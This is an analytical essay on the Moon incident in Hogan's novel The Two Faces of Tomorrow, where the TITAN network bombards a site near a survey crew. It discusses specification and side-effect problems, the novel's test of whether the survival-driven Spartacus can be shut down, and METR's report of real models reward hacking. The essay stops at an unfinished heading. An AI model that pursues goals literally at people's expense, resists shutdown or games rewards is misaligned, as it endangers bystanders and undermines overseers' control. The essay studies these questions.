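# The lunar bombardment in James P. Hogan's The Two Faces of Tomorrow

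## The novel and what happens on the Moon

*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* is a 1979 science fiction novel by the British writer James P. Hogan. It describes a mid-21st-century society that relies on a computer network called TITAN for much of its daily running, and its plot is about whether people can safely make that network more intelligent. The prologue shows why they doubt it. A survey team on the Moon asks TITAN to do a routine earth-moving job, and the network does it by using a freight launcher to throw rock at the site while the team is close by. The whole team narrowly survives, and the inquiry into the incident leads to the events in the rest of the book.

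*The Two Faces of Tomorrow* was Hogan's fourth novel. Tokyo Sogensha published a Japanese translation in 1983. Yukinobu Hoshino adapted the story into a manga, which Dark Horse published in English under the novel's title as a 576-page volume. Baen Books reprinted the novel with a later Hogan book in the omnibus *Cyber Rogues* (2015).

Hogan was an engineer before he wrote fiction. He grew up in London, left school at sixteen, won a scholarship and spent five years at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough studying electrical, electronic and mechanical engineering. After some years as a design engineer he moved into sales, working for Honeywell and then, in the 1970s, for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose computers many laboratories used. In Terry Hickman's 2003 profile for Strange Horizons he recalled travelling around Europe selling "real-time scientific and industrial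 computer control and instrumentation systems". A real-time system takes readings from physical equipment and responds while the process is still running, so its mistakes affect machinery and materials as well as data. He told Dave Truesdale (1993), in *Classic James P. Hogan Interview*, that his customers were physicists, chemists, astronomers and biologists. He began writing on an office bet, after his colleagues tired of his complaints about the ending of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he left DEC in the year *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* came out.

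Hogan sold control systems, and that experience shows in the novel. TITAN is a system of this kind on the scale of a civilisation, and the people who look after it talk like academic computer scientists. Johnny, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2017, mentioned a character whose dissertation is titled "Evolution of Objective Hierarchies in Goal-Oriented Self-Extending Program Structures". He thought it sounded much like papers he had heard at his own university.

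Hogan also acknowledged a debt to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. A reader on LibraryThing's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* page, who first read the book in 1991, noted the acknowledgement and thought TITAN resembled Minsky's "society of mind", the theory that a mind is made of many simple processes, none of them intelligent alone. Johnny goes further and traces to Hogan's consultations with Minsky the book's central worry, that a machine can carry out its instructions in ways that surprise the person who wrote them, and that a machine that learns will do so more often. This is plausible, but the link between those conversations and the lunar scene in particular is Johnny's own. Hogan and Minsky stayed in touch, and in 1993 Truesdale described Minsky pacing his living room over an idea that Hogan had brought him for a different novel.

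### TITAN, HESPER and the mass driver

Readers place the story in slightly different years. Johnny dates it to 2038, citing page 53, while a reviewer on LibraryThing puts it in the mid-2040s. The world is prosperous, with working fusion reactors, bases on the Moon and much industry in orbit, and the LibraryThing reviewers credit the TITAN network with bringing peace and ending hunger. The network exists because society has become too complicated for people to coordinate by hand. Mikiya Tani's *未来の二つの顔* (2015), a column in a Japanese computing magazine that takes its title from the translated novel, explains that people give the network a task, and it plans the work and procures the equipment without the user needing to know which machines will arrive.

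Some time before the story opens, engineers added self-teaching programs to TITAN. The novel calls them HESPER, for Heuristic Self-Programming Extendable Routine. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for finding a good answer without checking every possible one. HESPER let TITAN look for its own methods instead of depending on those a programmer had written in advance. Within certain limits, TITAN would offer the best it found. In a 2011 Goodreads review, Sean Randall quotes the novel's description of HESPER machines as learning machines capable of "identifying connections between previously nonrelated factors", which allowed them to solve new problems or find better solutions to old ones.

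Randall writes that HESPER machines were supposed to learn but not to "cross-connect", so in theory the machine that dealt with obstructions on the ground should have had no access to anything that could bombard them. The designers wanted programs that would find links between unrelated things, yet they also relied on those programs staying within their own departments. John Loyd, another Goodreads reviewer, describes TITAN as the system that integrated all the HESPER units on the Moon. If he is right, a route between the departments existed from the start.

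The remaining piece of equipment is the mass driver, an electromagnetic launcher that throws lunar material into space. In *Mass Drivers. From the ones who actually made the real ones*, the Space Studies Institute explains that small buckets of lunar soil accelerate along a looped track to a very high speed. At the release point, the soil flies on towards a construction site in space, while the buckets slow down, go round the loop and pick up another load. The idea appeals to engineers because material launched from the Moon has to overcome far less gravity than material launched from Earth. The Institute complains that novelists and game designers treat the device as a gun. Hogan's launcher, however, starts the book as freight equipment. According to Tani, it normally sends mineral resources into space.

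The launcher could still work as a gun. The Moon has no air to slow a falling load, so rock that comes back down hits the ground about as fast as it left the track. At 1.7 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of a low lunar orbit, each kilogram carries about 1.4 megajoules, a third of what a kilogram of TNT releases. A launcher that can deliver ore to a receiving station in space must also be accurate, and an operator would need to change only the speed and direction of the launch to hit a patch of lunar ground.

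### The job on the Moon

At the start of the episode, a crew has surveyed a stretch of lunar ground and concluded that an engineering project needs it reshaped. Readers remember the landform differently. Loyd describes a ridge, and Tani describes a rocky hill that was in the way. Of two other Goodreads reviewers, one remembers an old crater to level and the other a spot to excavate. A ridge or a hill best fits the dialogue Randall quotes, in which somebody simply wants the thing gone.

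According to Randall, before the system did anything, it prompted the operator for a priority and for any constraints on how the network could do the work. The operator gave the priority as "absolute best possible" and answered the prompt about constraints with "No, just get rid of it!"

A 2024 essay on Daily Kos describes this step differently. In its version, the crew gives TITAN its survey data and asks what resources are available for the work, and the network makes some connections of its own and goes ahead. Nobody has ordered anything yet in this version, which would shift much of the blame from the operator to the machine. Tani describes an instruction to remove the hill, and Loyd describes a priority request for help in removing the ridge. The instruction is better supported, since Randall quotes the scene and Tani and Loyd agree with him in substance. The versions may not conflict,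 because the crew could have sent its data, asked what was available and then answered the system's questions about priority and constraints in one exchange, and the essay could have compressed the last part.

The crew fully expects TITAN to assign earth-moving machines to clear the ground. According to Andrew Petalik's 2013 Goodreads review, the estimated completion time for such a job would normally be hours or days, depending on which machines were free. This time the estimate is only minutes.

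The figure looks like a glitch to the crew, because no bulldozer could reach the site and finish so quickly, but TITAN's estimates are usually right. In Petalik's retelling, the workers are puzzled and curious, and they stay to see what happens. The estimate is correct, and it is the only warning they get. They treat it as a mistake because they have already assumed how the work will be done. If they trusted it enough to ask what method could be so fast, they might leave.

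TITAN then hurls ore at the site from the mass driver, having found that this will move the ground as surely as any digging machine and far sooner. Loyd and Randall both speak of bombs, but Petalik describes raw ore, Tani names the mass driver, and a third Goodreads reader describes a computer-operated mass driver blasting the place with rocks. "Bombing" is best read as a loose word for the same thing. The network need not have controlled any weapons, since it had a launcher, a supply of ore, and presumably the site's location from the survey.

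Loyd counts five men near the site and says that the bombardment almost kills them. TITAN is not hostile to them, but in Petalik's reading it cannot comprehend that people are still there. The men survive, and the ground is cleared in record time. The Daily Kos essay calls the outcome a near-fatal disaster and "worse, completely unexpected". The surprise is what worries the experts in the story. They could have repaired a fault, but TITAN had done exactly what was requested, using abilities that its designers had deliberately given it.

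The cover copy on Goodreads suggests instead that the network's decisions were already causing "too many near-fatal accidents", and one reviewer there also writes of accidents around the globe. Readers who follow the plot more closely treat the lunar incident as the event that triggers the rest of the story, and the experts' surprise makes more sense if they had seen nothing like it before.

### What follows in Washington

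The novel's main character, Raymond Dyer, is not on the Moon when this happens. He leads a group of computer scientists at the City University of New York whose project, FISE, tries to teach a program common sense in a simulated environment. He also had a large part in creating the problem, since Tani describes him as the principal researcher on HESPER. When Hogan introduces him, a reporter named Laura Fenning is visiting the laboratory and pressing him on whether he and his colleagues really understand what they are building. In Daily Kos's retelling, he assures her that everything is under control and that no serious obstacle lies ahead, although the prologue has already shown readers otherwise.

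The news brings a summons to Washington and puts the funding of Dyer's own project at risk. According to one Goodreads reviewer, the authorities halt the learning program on the Moon until somebody can show that it is safe. Officials must also make a larger decision about TITAN as a whole. They can remove HESPER and return to the older network, keep HESPER and hope it is safe, or replace it with something more intelligent. Randall quotes a line saying that if the government has put "a potential lunatic in charge of the planet", it wants to know quickly.

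Removing HESPER is the obvious course, but the novel shows why it would hurt. Tani reports that many people in the story cannot imagine going back to life without it. The tasks that TITAN handles will also keep getting harder, so the old network would become a bottleneck and slow growth. One speech compares the situation to owning a house. The owner knows that repairs will cost money some day but does not move into a tree to avoid them: "You accept the risk because the benefits outweigh it."

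The case for replacing TITAN starts from Dyer's view that any problem is easy to solve if nothing limits the choice of method. On that view, TITAN needs to understand more of what people take for granted, and a less capable network would not understand it either. Loyd recounts that a colleague brings Dyer to the Washington hearing to argue for a more intelligent system, but Dyer is a reluctant witness. He wants his research to continue, and FISE might well supply the common sense that TITAN lacks, but three years earlier he was just as sure that nothing could go wrong with HESPER.

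Dyer also fears that a system that keeps teaching itself might acquire something like a survival instinct, and that people might then be unable to switch it off. In a passage on page 86, quoted in Chris Branch's 2025 Goodreads review, the reasoning is that a system with some overriding purpose would soon work out that its own continued existence was "an essential prerequisite" to achieving it. TITAN showed no such instinct on the Moon, where it was only clearing ground. But Dyer argues that a replacement clever enough to avoid the first accident might be capable of a much worse one, and that nobody should test this by connecting it to the whole planet.

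The officials agree that a test has to come first, and a few weeks later Dyer's suggestion for one becomes Project Janus. The team installs a successor system called Spartacus on a nearly finished space station, far enough from Earth to be expendable. They give Spartacus a survival instinct from the outset and then attack it to learn whether people can still shut it down. The resulting battle fills roughly the last half of the book and ends when Spartacus comes to recognise the humans as fellow intelligences.

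## Why a planner would choose bombardment

The novel explains what TITAN did on the Moon through Dyer's view that any problem is easy when nothing limits the method. Tani reports his example that one sure way to get rid of a cat's fleas is to throw the cat into an incinerator.

The method kills every flea, but nobody would accept it, because people usually treat a cat for fleas in order to keep the cat. Wanting to keep the cat is an unstated constraint, a limit on acceptable methods that people assume and do not say. People leave such constraints out of almost every request and rarely notice, because the listener usually shares them. When the listener does not, the result is literal goal pursuit, in which the listener achieves the goal exactly as stated and ignores what the person took for granted. Dyer reads the lunar incident as a case of this, since the crew asked for the hill to be removed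 without saying that they also wanted to survive.

An ordinary programming error is easier to deal with. Minsky recalls in *Part VI. Common Sense* that people joked about the first computers because a tiny mistake in a program could wipe out a client's bank account or trap the machine in a loop. An engineer who searched TITAN's planning code for such a mistake might find that every line works as intended.

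### A planner that counts only time

The planner discards every plan that fails to clear the ground. From the rest, it picks the one that clears the ground in the fewest hours, regardless of how many deaths to expect.

That rule does not include H(p), so H(p) cannot affect the choice. The planner would still pick the fastest plan if its expected deaths rose from zero to five, the number of men near the site. Unlike this planner, even a reckless foreman gives safety some weight against speed, so a large enough danger will stop him.

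The operator set the priority as "absolute best possible" without specifying what "best" measures. Time is the natural guess, since the network replied with a completion time and then cleared the ground faster than anyone had before. If it was minimising energy or wear on the machines instead, the same argument holds with that quantity in place of T.

In an example with invented numbers, diggers would need 720 hours and put nobody at risk. The mass driver would need one hour, with a 0.5 chance of killing one person. Judged on time alone, the mass driver is better by 719 hours.

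Suppose the planner minimises T(p) + wH(p), where w is the number of hours of delay it will accept to prevent one death. The diggers score 720 and the mass driver scores 1 + 0.5w. The planner therefore chooses the diggers only if w exceeds 719/0.5 = 1,438 hours per death, or about sixty days.

Hardly anyone would object to two months of digging if it saved a life, so the engineers would not need to choose the value of w precisely. The damage came from leaving the term out, since almost any value a decent person would choose is large enough.

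The example is too favorable to the planner because it offers only a fast deadly plan and a slow safe one. The survey team presumably wouldn't have objected to the mass driver if they had been out of range. A third plan, also invented, would be to radio the team, wait while they drive out of range, and then bombard the hill.

| Plan | Hours, T | Expected deaths, H | Score, T + wH |
|---|---|---|---|
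| Diggers | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| Bombard at once | 1 | 0.5 | 1 + 0.5w |
| Warn the crew, then bombard | 3 | 0.001 | 3 + 0.001w |

The third plan, which warns the crew first, beats immediate bombardment once w exceeds 2/0.499, or about four hours per death. It remains the best plan until w reaches 717,000 hours, roughly 82 years, when the diggers come out ahead because they carry no risk. If w is zero, the planner bombards immediately to save two hours. A planner that gives no weight to deaths will therefore reject even a two-minute delay that would prevent one.

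The planner could forecast the deaths perfectly and still choose the same plan, because its rule does not take them into account. This makes the literal reading strong, since greater intelligence alone does not fix the fault and may well make it worse.

Before HESPER, TITAN used a list of methods written by programmers, and presumably none of those methods involved shelling a work site. The old network may have given no more weight to human safety than the new one did, but it did not need to as long as the programmers left out methods that would kill people. HESPER made the list longer, which can make the fastest plan faster but never slower. In the example, the fastest plan takes 720 hours with only diggers on the list and one hour with the mass driver added. The programmers had checked the old methods as they wrote them, but nobody had checked the new plan.

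The limits HESPER's designers had set evidently did not cover this case. Designers set limits against the dangers they can think of, and HESPER was meant to find things its designers had not thought of.

### Asking the operator

TITAN asked the operator for constraints, and the operator gave none. A more careful answer would have helped, but a complete one would have had to list every method the network must not use, including methods that had never occurred to anyone. Bombarding the hill with ore would not have been on the list because no one had thought of it, which is also why the crew took the completion time for a glitch.

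People are much better at recognising a bad plan than at listing bad plans in advance. TITAN gave the crew the time but not the method. If it had told them it was about to throw ore at the site from the mass driver, any of the five men would have objected at once.

A planner that describes its plan before acting would have avoided this accident. This is probably the easiest remedy, and it needs no theory of common sense. But any large plan has thousands of consequences, most of them dull, and nobody will read them all before a routine job. The planner must choose which ones to mention. To choose well, it needs a way to identify the ones people would object to, which TITAN lacked.

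### Why one more rule is not enough

The engineers might respond by forbidding any plan that harms a person. Taken literally, this rule would also forbid the diggers, since no earth-moving machine is perfectly safe. In practice they would set a threshold, such as requiring H(p) to be below 0.01. This would rule out immediate bombardment, and the best remaining plan would be to warn the crew and then bombard, which takes three hours.

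Suppose a communications relay stands four kilometres from the hill. Debris from an impact travels far in the Moon's weak gravity. A fragment that leaves the ground at 100 metres per second and an angle of 45 degrees lands about six kilometres away. A gentler bombardment with smaller loads might take ten hours and spare the relay. But the rule covers only people, so the planner chooses the three-hour plan and the relay is lost.

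The engineers can write a second rule to protect installations, but it would not cover the ice deposit that another team wanted to sample, or the receiving station in space, which has not received its ore because the ore was used to destroy the hill. A planner that gives no weight to something will not take even an extra minute to spare it, so the thing may survive only by luck, when sparing it takes no extra time.

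This gap between the objective people give a system and what they want from it is called the specification problem. In their teaching slides *Alignment*, Moore and Gottlieb divide a class into red and blue teams and give them moral goals, such as maximising the well-being of all sentient beings or making the worst-off as well-off as possible. The red team looks for ways to satisfy the goal as written with a bad result. The blue team then rewrites the goal to keep its original intention and make it harder to abuse. The lunar rules would suit the same exercise, and a red team could offer the relay as a way to satisfy the rule about people with a bad result.

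The comparison overstates the danger a little. A red team looks for harmful plans, whereas TITAN was looking for fast ones, and a fast plan is sometimes harmless. But some fast plans are harmful, and a planner that searches widely enough will find them without aiming to cause harm.

The psychologist Gary Marcus was more pessimistic about patches. In a 2012 New Yorker article, he imagined that an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. He thought almost any easy fix would lead to another version of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the story in which an apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes the article in order to dispute such scenarios.

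That is too strong a verdict on rules in general. A rule against harming people would have protected the survey team, assuming the network could tell where they were, and losing a relay is much better than losing five men. Human engineering also relies on long lists of rules, many of them added after accidents. Those lists work tolerably well because builders mostly use methods that others have used before, so past accidents are a fair guide to future ones. They are less reliable for HESPER because its whole purpose was to find methods with no history, and rules based on experience with diggers offer little guidance on mass drivers.

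### Side effects in general

A side effect is a change that a plan causes besides its goal. The deaths, the broken relay, the missing ore and the burnt cat are all side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda on accidents in machine learning by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the standard modern illustration. In the example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. Going around the vase takes longer and earns nothing extra, so the robot will probably knock it over.

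Neither the vase nor the survey team appears in the objective, and sparing either one takes extra time. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about all the others. They also wanted a solution that did not require designers to list everything a robot should leave alone, because they expected such lists to fail, much as the lunar rules do.

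One of their suggestions was to penalise change as such. In the notation above, the planner would minimise T(p) + kC(p), where C(p) measures how much the plan alters the world and k sets the weight of that penalty. Nobody has to mention the relay, because destroying it counts as a change. However, C(p) is hard to measure. If it compares the world before and after the plan, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, including ones that people want. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but somebody still has to decide how large each change is. Removing a hill on the Moon shifts thousands of tonnes of rock, while killing a man alters some eighty kilograms of matter, so a measure based on mass would hardly count the killing. To get the sizes right, the designers would have to put human priorities back into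 the measure.

Another idea from Amodei and colleagues is closer to Hogan's. Different jobs have different goals, but the side effects people dislike are often the same. A painting robot and a cleaning robot, for example, should both avoid knocking over furniture. A system might therefore learn what to avoid on one job and apply it to the next. In the novel, Dyer hopes to do roughly this with lessons learned in a kitchen.

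### Hector and the egg

Dyer's project is FISE, which Tani expands as "Functional Integrations using Simulated Environment". Tani says its purpose is to learn tacit knowledge, which people have but do not put into words. Children pick it up as they grow, with nervous systems that evolution has fitted to the world, but a program has neither advantage. According to Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, Dyer's laboratory tests how well the researchers can teach programs to act safely and predictably in its simulation.

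The pupil is a simulated character called Hector, who tries to fry an egg in one scene. A LibraryThing reviewer loved how the scene illustrated the difference between intelligence and common sense. Another reviewer there described common sense as the "unspoken constraints" on which solutions a computer may use, which is the same point Dyer makes about the cat.

Cooking an egg is a good example because it is so easy for a person. A recipe does not say that the pan should be the right way up, that the shell goes in the bin, or that somebody should turn off the stove afterwards. Researchers who try to express common sense in formal logic have used a similar task, cracking an egg into a bowl, as a test problem. Even that requires facts about liquids, gravity, containers and how hard to hit a shell.

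With correction, nobody has to state all this in advance. The trainer watches and objects to anything absurd. This uses people's ability to recognise a bad plan, which the prompt about constraints did not. Mistakes in a simulation also do no real damage, so a simulated kitchen fire can be repeated as often as necessary.

What the pupil learns from a correction depends on how it generalises. In an invented example, Hector tries to dry a wet dog in the oven and the trainer stops him. The narrowest lesson is to keep dogs out of ovens. A wider one is to keep animals away from dangerous heat, and the widest is that no living thing should be where the plan will hurt it. Only the last protects a survey team beside a lunar hill. All three fit the correction equally well, so the trainer needs further examples to separate them, such as ones involving a cat, a freezer or a child near a bonfire. With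 enough variety, the pupil could learn an estimate of H(p) that works for plans nobody has shown it, which would be far more useful than a list of rules.

If a hazard turns up by chance in one training session out of 10,000, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the pupil has never met it after 10,000 sessions. After 50,000 sessions the chance is below one per cent. Longer training therefore helps with rare hazards, but not with hazards that cannot occur in the simulation.

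A real kitchen simulator shows how easily a simulation can leave out harm to bystanders. *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), by Philip Agre and Ian Horswill, describes TOAST, a program that simulates a short-order cook among ovens, pans, cutting boards, globs of pancake batter, individual eggs and customers. Each action in TOAST may change the states of the objects it involves, "but no others". This is a sensible simplification for studying how a cook organises the work, and Agre and Horswill were not trying to teach safety. But it rules out side effects on bystanders by definition. If frying involves an egg, a pan and a stove, the curtains cannot catch fire, so a pupil could never learn there to look at the curtains. A lunar simulator built on the same principle would list only the launcher, the ore and the hill, so the bombardment could not harm the five men in the simulation.

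Hogan's laboratory may well use a richer simulation than that, but its designers decide what it contains, and they are likely to leave out some of the same things that people forget to mention in a request. Hector also has only kitchen tools, so a habit that ruins breakfast can seem harmless even though it could be dangerous if the same program controlled a mass driver.

Training has to change both what the planner can predict and what it minimises. If the planner estimates H(p) as zero because it has no information that anyone is near the hill, then wH(p) is also zero, however large w is. In that case training should help directly, by teaching the program what its actions do to people. But a program could learn from Hector's kitchen what falling rock does to a human body and still choose its plans by T(p) alone.

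The novel seems to aim at both. At one point in the simulation, Hector protects his dog. A LibraryThing reviewer reads this as foreshadowing the ending, when Spartacus holds off a nuclear detonation aboard the station. More knowledge about dogs would not by itself give a program a reason to protect one.

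## How later writers explain the incident

Few people have written about the lunar incident, and nearly all of them were recommending the book. Two give it more than a passing mention: Tani, writing for Japanese computer scientists in 2015, and an essayist writing for the American political site Daily Kos in July 2024. They disagree about what went wrong. An engineer who accepted Tani's explanation would try to teach the network more about people, while one who accepted the essayist's might start by limiting its freedom to act.

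### A recommendation to computer scientists

Tani worked in technology strategy at the electronics company NEC, after a research career in natural language processing, copyright management and security. His column is part of a series in which members of the Information Processing Society of Japan recommend a favourite book. He had read the novel at university, when he felt that even a very able theorist could do nothing against people with power. Hogan's optimism about research helped him get back to work. By 2015, during the deep learning boom, he thought the theme suited the times, and he urged young computing researchers to read the novel.

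He describes the bombardment as an optimisation that went further than anyone had anticipated. He admires the logic of Dyer's remark about the cat and the incinerator, and he presents FISE as the work that should prevent such accidents.

The remedy does not quite match the remark. Somebody who puts a cat in an incinerator already knows what fire does to it, so teaching him more about fire won't help. FISE could still help if tacit knowledge includes knowledge of what people want. A program could learn that owners want to keep their cats much as it learns that eggs break, though its goals would still have to give that fact some weight.

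Tani's reading of the lunar scene does not seem to have started a discussion, although Hogan was popular in Japan, where fans voted him three Seiun awards, according to LibraryThing. Tani's magazine carried another article on Hogan's work five months later, but Kentaro Fukuchi of Meiji University wrote it about a different novel, *The Genesis Machine*, and how people in fiction operate their computers.

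### Emergent behaviour

The Daily Kos essayist had a political purpose. Companies were rushing to make money from AI, and the essayist liked that Hogan's characters do not leave the problem to the market.

The essay starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The essayist doubts that a robot would understand what a human being is, or what counts as an injury. This doubt matters for the lunar incident, because TITAN would still have thrown the rock if it had obeyed the First Law perfectly but had no record of anyone near the hill.

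The essayist describes the accident as an example of "emergent behavior" produced by Dyer's technology. The term usually means behaviour that comes from the interaction of many parts and that nobody designed into any one of them. The term fits Randall's report that the HESPER machines should not have been able to cross-connect. The bombardment needed both a program for clearing obstructions, which had no launcher, and a program for launching ore, which had no reason to aim at a hill.

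But "emergent" describes how the plan arose, and it would apply equally to a good plan. If the same programs had combined to bring the crew's supplies a day early, that would also have been emergent, but officials would have had no reason to call Dyer to Washington. The essayist uses the word mainly to argue that because nobody predicted this plan, nobody can say what the network might do next. That is a fair reason to test such a system somewhere remote, as the officials in the novel do, but it does not help them decide what to change.

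The essayist also writes that the system makes connections "on its own initiative" and carries out the result. In this version, the crew had sent only its survey data and a query about resources, so nobody had ordered the work. HESPER was meant to find connections without help, but starting work without an order would be a separate and more alarming fault.

### Readers and the manga

One LibraryThing reviewer writes that the computer nearly killed people by being "logical, but not reasonable". The same reviewer describes Dyer's solution as common sense and then as a conscience. Common sense might let the network recognize that falling rock kills people, but it would need a conscience to have a reason to care. A handful of reader reviews is only slight evidence of how people understood the book.

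The LibraryThing reader who first read the book in 1991 comes closer to explaining how the incident happened. That reader says a computer can be a menace without being aware of humans, if it discovers by experiment that some action helps it satisfy an obsession. The remark is chiefly about Spartacus, but most of it also fits TITAN, although TITAN found its method by calculation rather than experiment. Another LibraryThing reviewer was pleased that no stupid or blindly ambitious character causes the trouble. That is fair to the operator on the Moon, whose careless answer would have been harmless with any earlier machine.

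Yukinobu Hoshino adapted the novel as a manga. Anime News Network's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow (manga)* dates the Japanese original, published by Kodansha, to October 1993. Dark Horse issued it in English in thirteen parts in 1997 and 1998, and as a single volume in April 2007. D. Morris recommended it in *Beat's Bizarre Adventure*, The Beat's weekly comics column, writing that Titan "misinterprets a building command", destroys a section of the Moon and endangers many lives. The accident in the novel is much smaller and involves one hill and five men. Hoshino may have enlarged it, or Morris may have summarised it loosely.

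Morris's word "misinterprets" also changes the explanation, because it implies that the command had a correct meaning and the machine got it wrong. In the novel, the words "just get rid of it" do allow a bombardment. The word is reasonable if understanding a request includes understanding its purpose, as it does between people. Most people would say that a handyman who was asked to get rid of a wasps' nest and burned down the house had misunderstood. But "misinterprets" makes the accident sound like a failure to parse a sentence.

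Most descriptions of the book leave out the Moon. Dark Horse's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow #1 (of 13)* promotes the first issue with a question about how to tell whether the computers in charge of civilisation are trustworthy, then moves on to the battle. A 1999 review at SFBook treats the novel as a story about survival instinct and complains that the fighting leaves the novel's original question unanswered. None of the twelve Goodreads reviews of the manga discusses the lunar accident. Atomic Avenue, which lists comics for sale, does mention "intelligent computers run amok on the moon", but most of the story takes place on a space station.

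Nobody on AI safety forums seems to have made much of the scene, although members do cite fiction. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early thinking about AI risk includes *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by Dennis Feltham Jones in which two superpowers race to build intelligent computers and one of the machines takes control of the planet. TITAN takes control of nothing on the Moon, so the scene illustrates that danger poorly. Writers can already use the Sorcerer's Apprentice to illustrate the danger the scene does show, without having to explain how lunar freight works.

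In *Mind Matters*, a non-fiction book about AI published nearly twenty years after the novel, Hogan returned to the difference between what a sentence literally means and what the speaker intends. Fran Van Cleave (1998), who reviewed the book while writing a story with an AI character, particularly valued its discussion of how hard it is to program "common sense" meanings in English.

### Objective, knowledge or authority

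These explanations point to three possible faults. The network's objective may have left out something people cared about. The network may have lacked the knowledge that men were near the hill or that falling rock would hurt them. Or it may have acted without authority, if the crew had asked only for information.

The job went very well by the standard the operator had set, which supports the view that the objective was faulty, as does Dyer's remark about the cat. The remedy would be a better objective, such as one that weighs expected deaths against hours saved. However, the retellings give only the operator's request, not the rule the network used to rank its plans. That rule may have given human life great weight, while the network had no information that anyone was there.

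Petalik's retelling, in which TITAN cannot comprehend that people are still there, favours the explanation that the system lacked knowledge. The novel's focus on common sense also favours it, since Minsky treated common sense largely as a matter of knowledge. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, he recalls that early AI programs showed no sign of common sense. The chess programs could not recognise text, the theorem provers could not play chess, and getting two different programs to cooperate remained almost impossible. Hogan imagined programs that could cooperate and were more dangerous as a result.

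In a 1998 New York Times interview, which appears in Afflictor's *Could You Get Machines To The Point Where They Can Deal With…*, Minsky defined common sense as knowing perhaps 30 or 50 million things and storing them so that a person can draw analogies. He said that someone with common sense files things by what they are useful for rather than classifying them literally. By that standard TITAN did rather well, because it used the mass driver, which a literal classification would put under freight, as a tool for moving a hill. But it missed the next analogy, that rock which breaks up a hill can also injure or kill a person. Extra knowledge could therefore make such a network more inventive before making it any safer.

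The right remedy depends on what information the network lacked. If it had no record of where the men were, a radio beacon on each spacesuit would have been enough, and the government would hardly need a space station to look for an answer. If it had no information about what an impact does to a person, it would need something like FISE. Dyer and the officials act as though the second case were true, but they may have been wrong.

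Nobody in any of the retellings tries a fairly simple experiment that would distinguish missing information from a faulty objective. The engineers could disconnect the launcher, enter the positions of the five men and the effects of an impact on them, and ask the network for a plan again. A different plan would mean that the network had lacked information, while the same plan would mean that its objective was faulty.

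The missing-authority explanation has the weakest support because it depends on the Daily Kos version of the request, which is the less well supported one. A narrower complaint is still reasonable, since the crew could order the removal of a hill but probably could not have ordered a freight launcher to stop shipping ore and fire at the ground. On Earth, a foreman with permission to clear a site would have to ask a railway's operator before using the railway to do it. TITAN controlled both the job and the launcher, so there was no separate operator to ask.

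The remedy for missing authority is to require a person to approve the plan before the network carries it out. This would have saved the men even if the deeper fault lay in the objective or in the network's knowledge, provided that the request named the launcher and its target. But approval doesn't change the planner, which would go on proposing bombardments, and a tired supervisor might eventually accept one.

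Hogan's characters put more trust in being able to switch a system off. In a passage of the novel that Baen has put online, a scientist named Krantz briefs the Janus team on the units that hold Spartacus together. He says that if people can always shut those units down, they can be sure of "retaining ultimate control over the system", and that the project will test whether Spartacus can prevent this. But an off switch would have done little for the survey team, because the rock was already in flight by the time they had a reason to use one.

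### How well "specification problem" fits

The request was underspecified, but so are most of the requests that digging crews carry out safely every day. An explanation of the accident must also account for why the network failed to fill in what the request left out. The scene is consistent with both a faulty objective and missing knowledge.

The label is still better than the alternatives, because "emergent behaviour" covers pleasant surprises as well as dangerous ones, and "misinterprets" suggests that the operator's words contained the safe meaning.

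The label leaves open whether the fault lay in the operator's request, written in a few seconds, or in the rule that turns any request into a plan, which the engineers had years to write. If only the request was bad, the government could train its operators better and leave TITAN unchanged. But the prompt about constraints suggests that the problem began with the engineers' design. If they had built protection for people into every plan, they would not have let an operator waive it by answering "No", so they probably left safety to the operator.

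## Whether real AI systems fail in this way

Hogan's network learned by searching for methods that worked. Today's best-known AI systems are language models, which learn first from vast amounts of human writing, including safety manuals, accident reports and arguments about who is to blame when people get hurt. If someone described TITAN's plan to one of these models, it would very probably respond immediately that the plan might kill the survey team. Some writers conclude that stories about literal-minded machines are out of date, while others expect this kind of failure to return as developers change their training methods.

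### Barnett and the cauldron

For years the literal-minded machine was a standard example at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a man who wants his mother out of a burning building and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out of it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, retold the Sorcerer's Apprentice in a 2017 talk and called it "pretty realistic" by the standards of fiction about AI. He said the flood happened because Mickey Mouse left things he cared about out of the broom's objective. Dyer's explanation of the accident on the Moon is similar.

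In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had weakened these examples because it generally did what he intended instead of what he literally asked. He did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at any similar task.

In Barnett's reading, MIRI's writers had thought it would be hard to specify a function that ranks outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, and also hard to make a machine pursue the outcomes it ranks highly. His claim concerns only the first problem. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing the function, because it can judge an outcome described to it nearly as well as an average person can. TITAN's engineers could have used such a model to screen each plan for anything people would object to, which would have given a planner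 that counts only hours some way to take deaths into account.

Rob Bensinger's MIRI essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" gives the usual reply, that a machine may understand a wish perfectly and still act on a different objective. Barnett accepted this and never claimed that GPT-4 cared about people. He complained that MIRI's writers had once said it would be hard to make a machine understand what people want and hard to make it care, but now spoke as if only the second had ever worried them.

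By 2025 even people reporting bad behaviour by AI models took it for granted that the models understood what their designers wanted. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, credited modern language models with "a relatively nuanced understanding of their designers' intentions" when explaining why it was troubling that they cheated anyway.

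### Why Byrnes expects the literal genie to return

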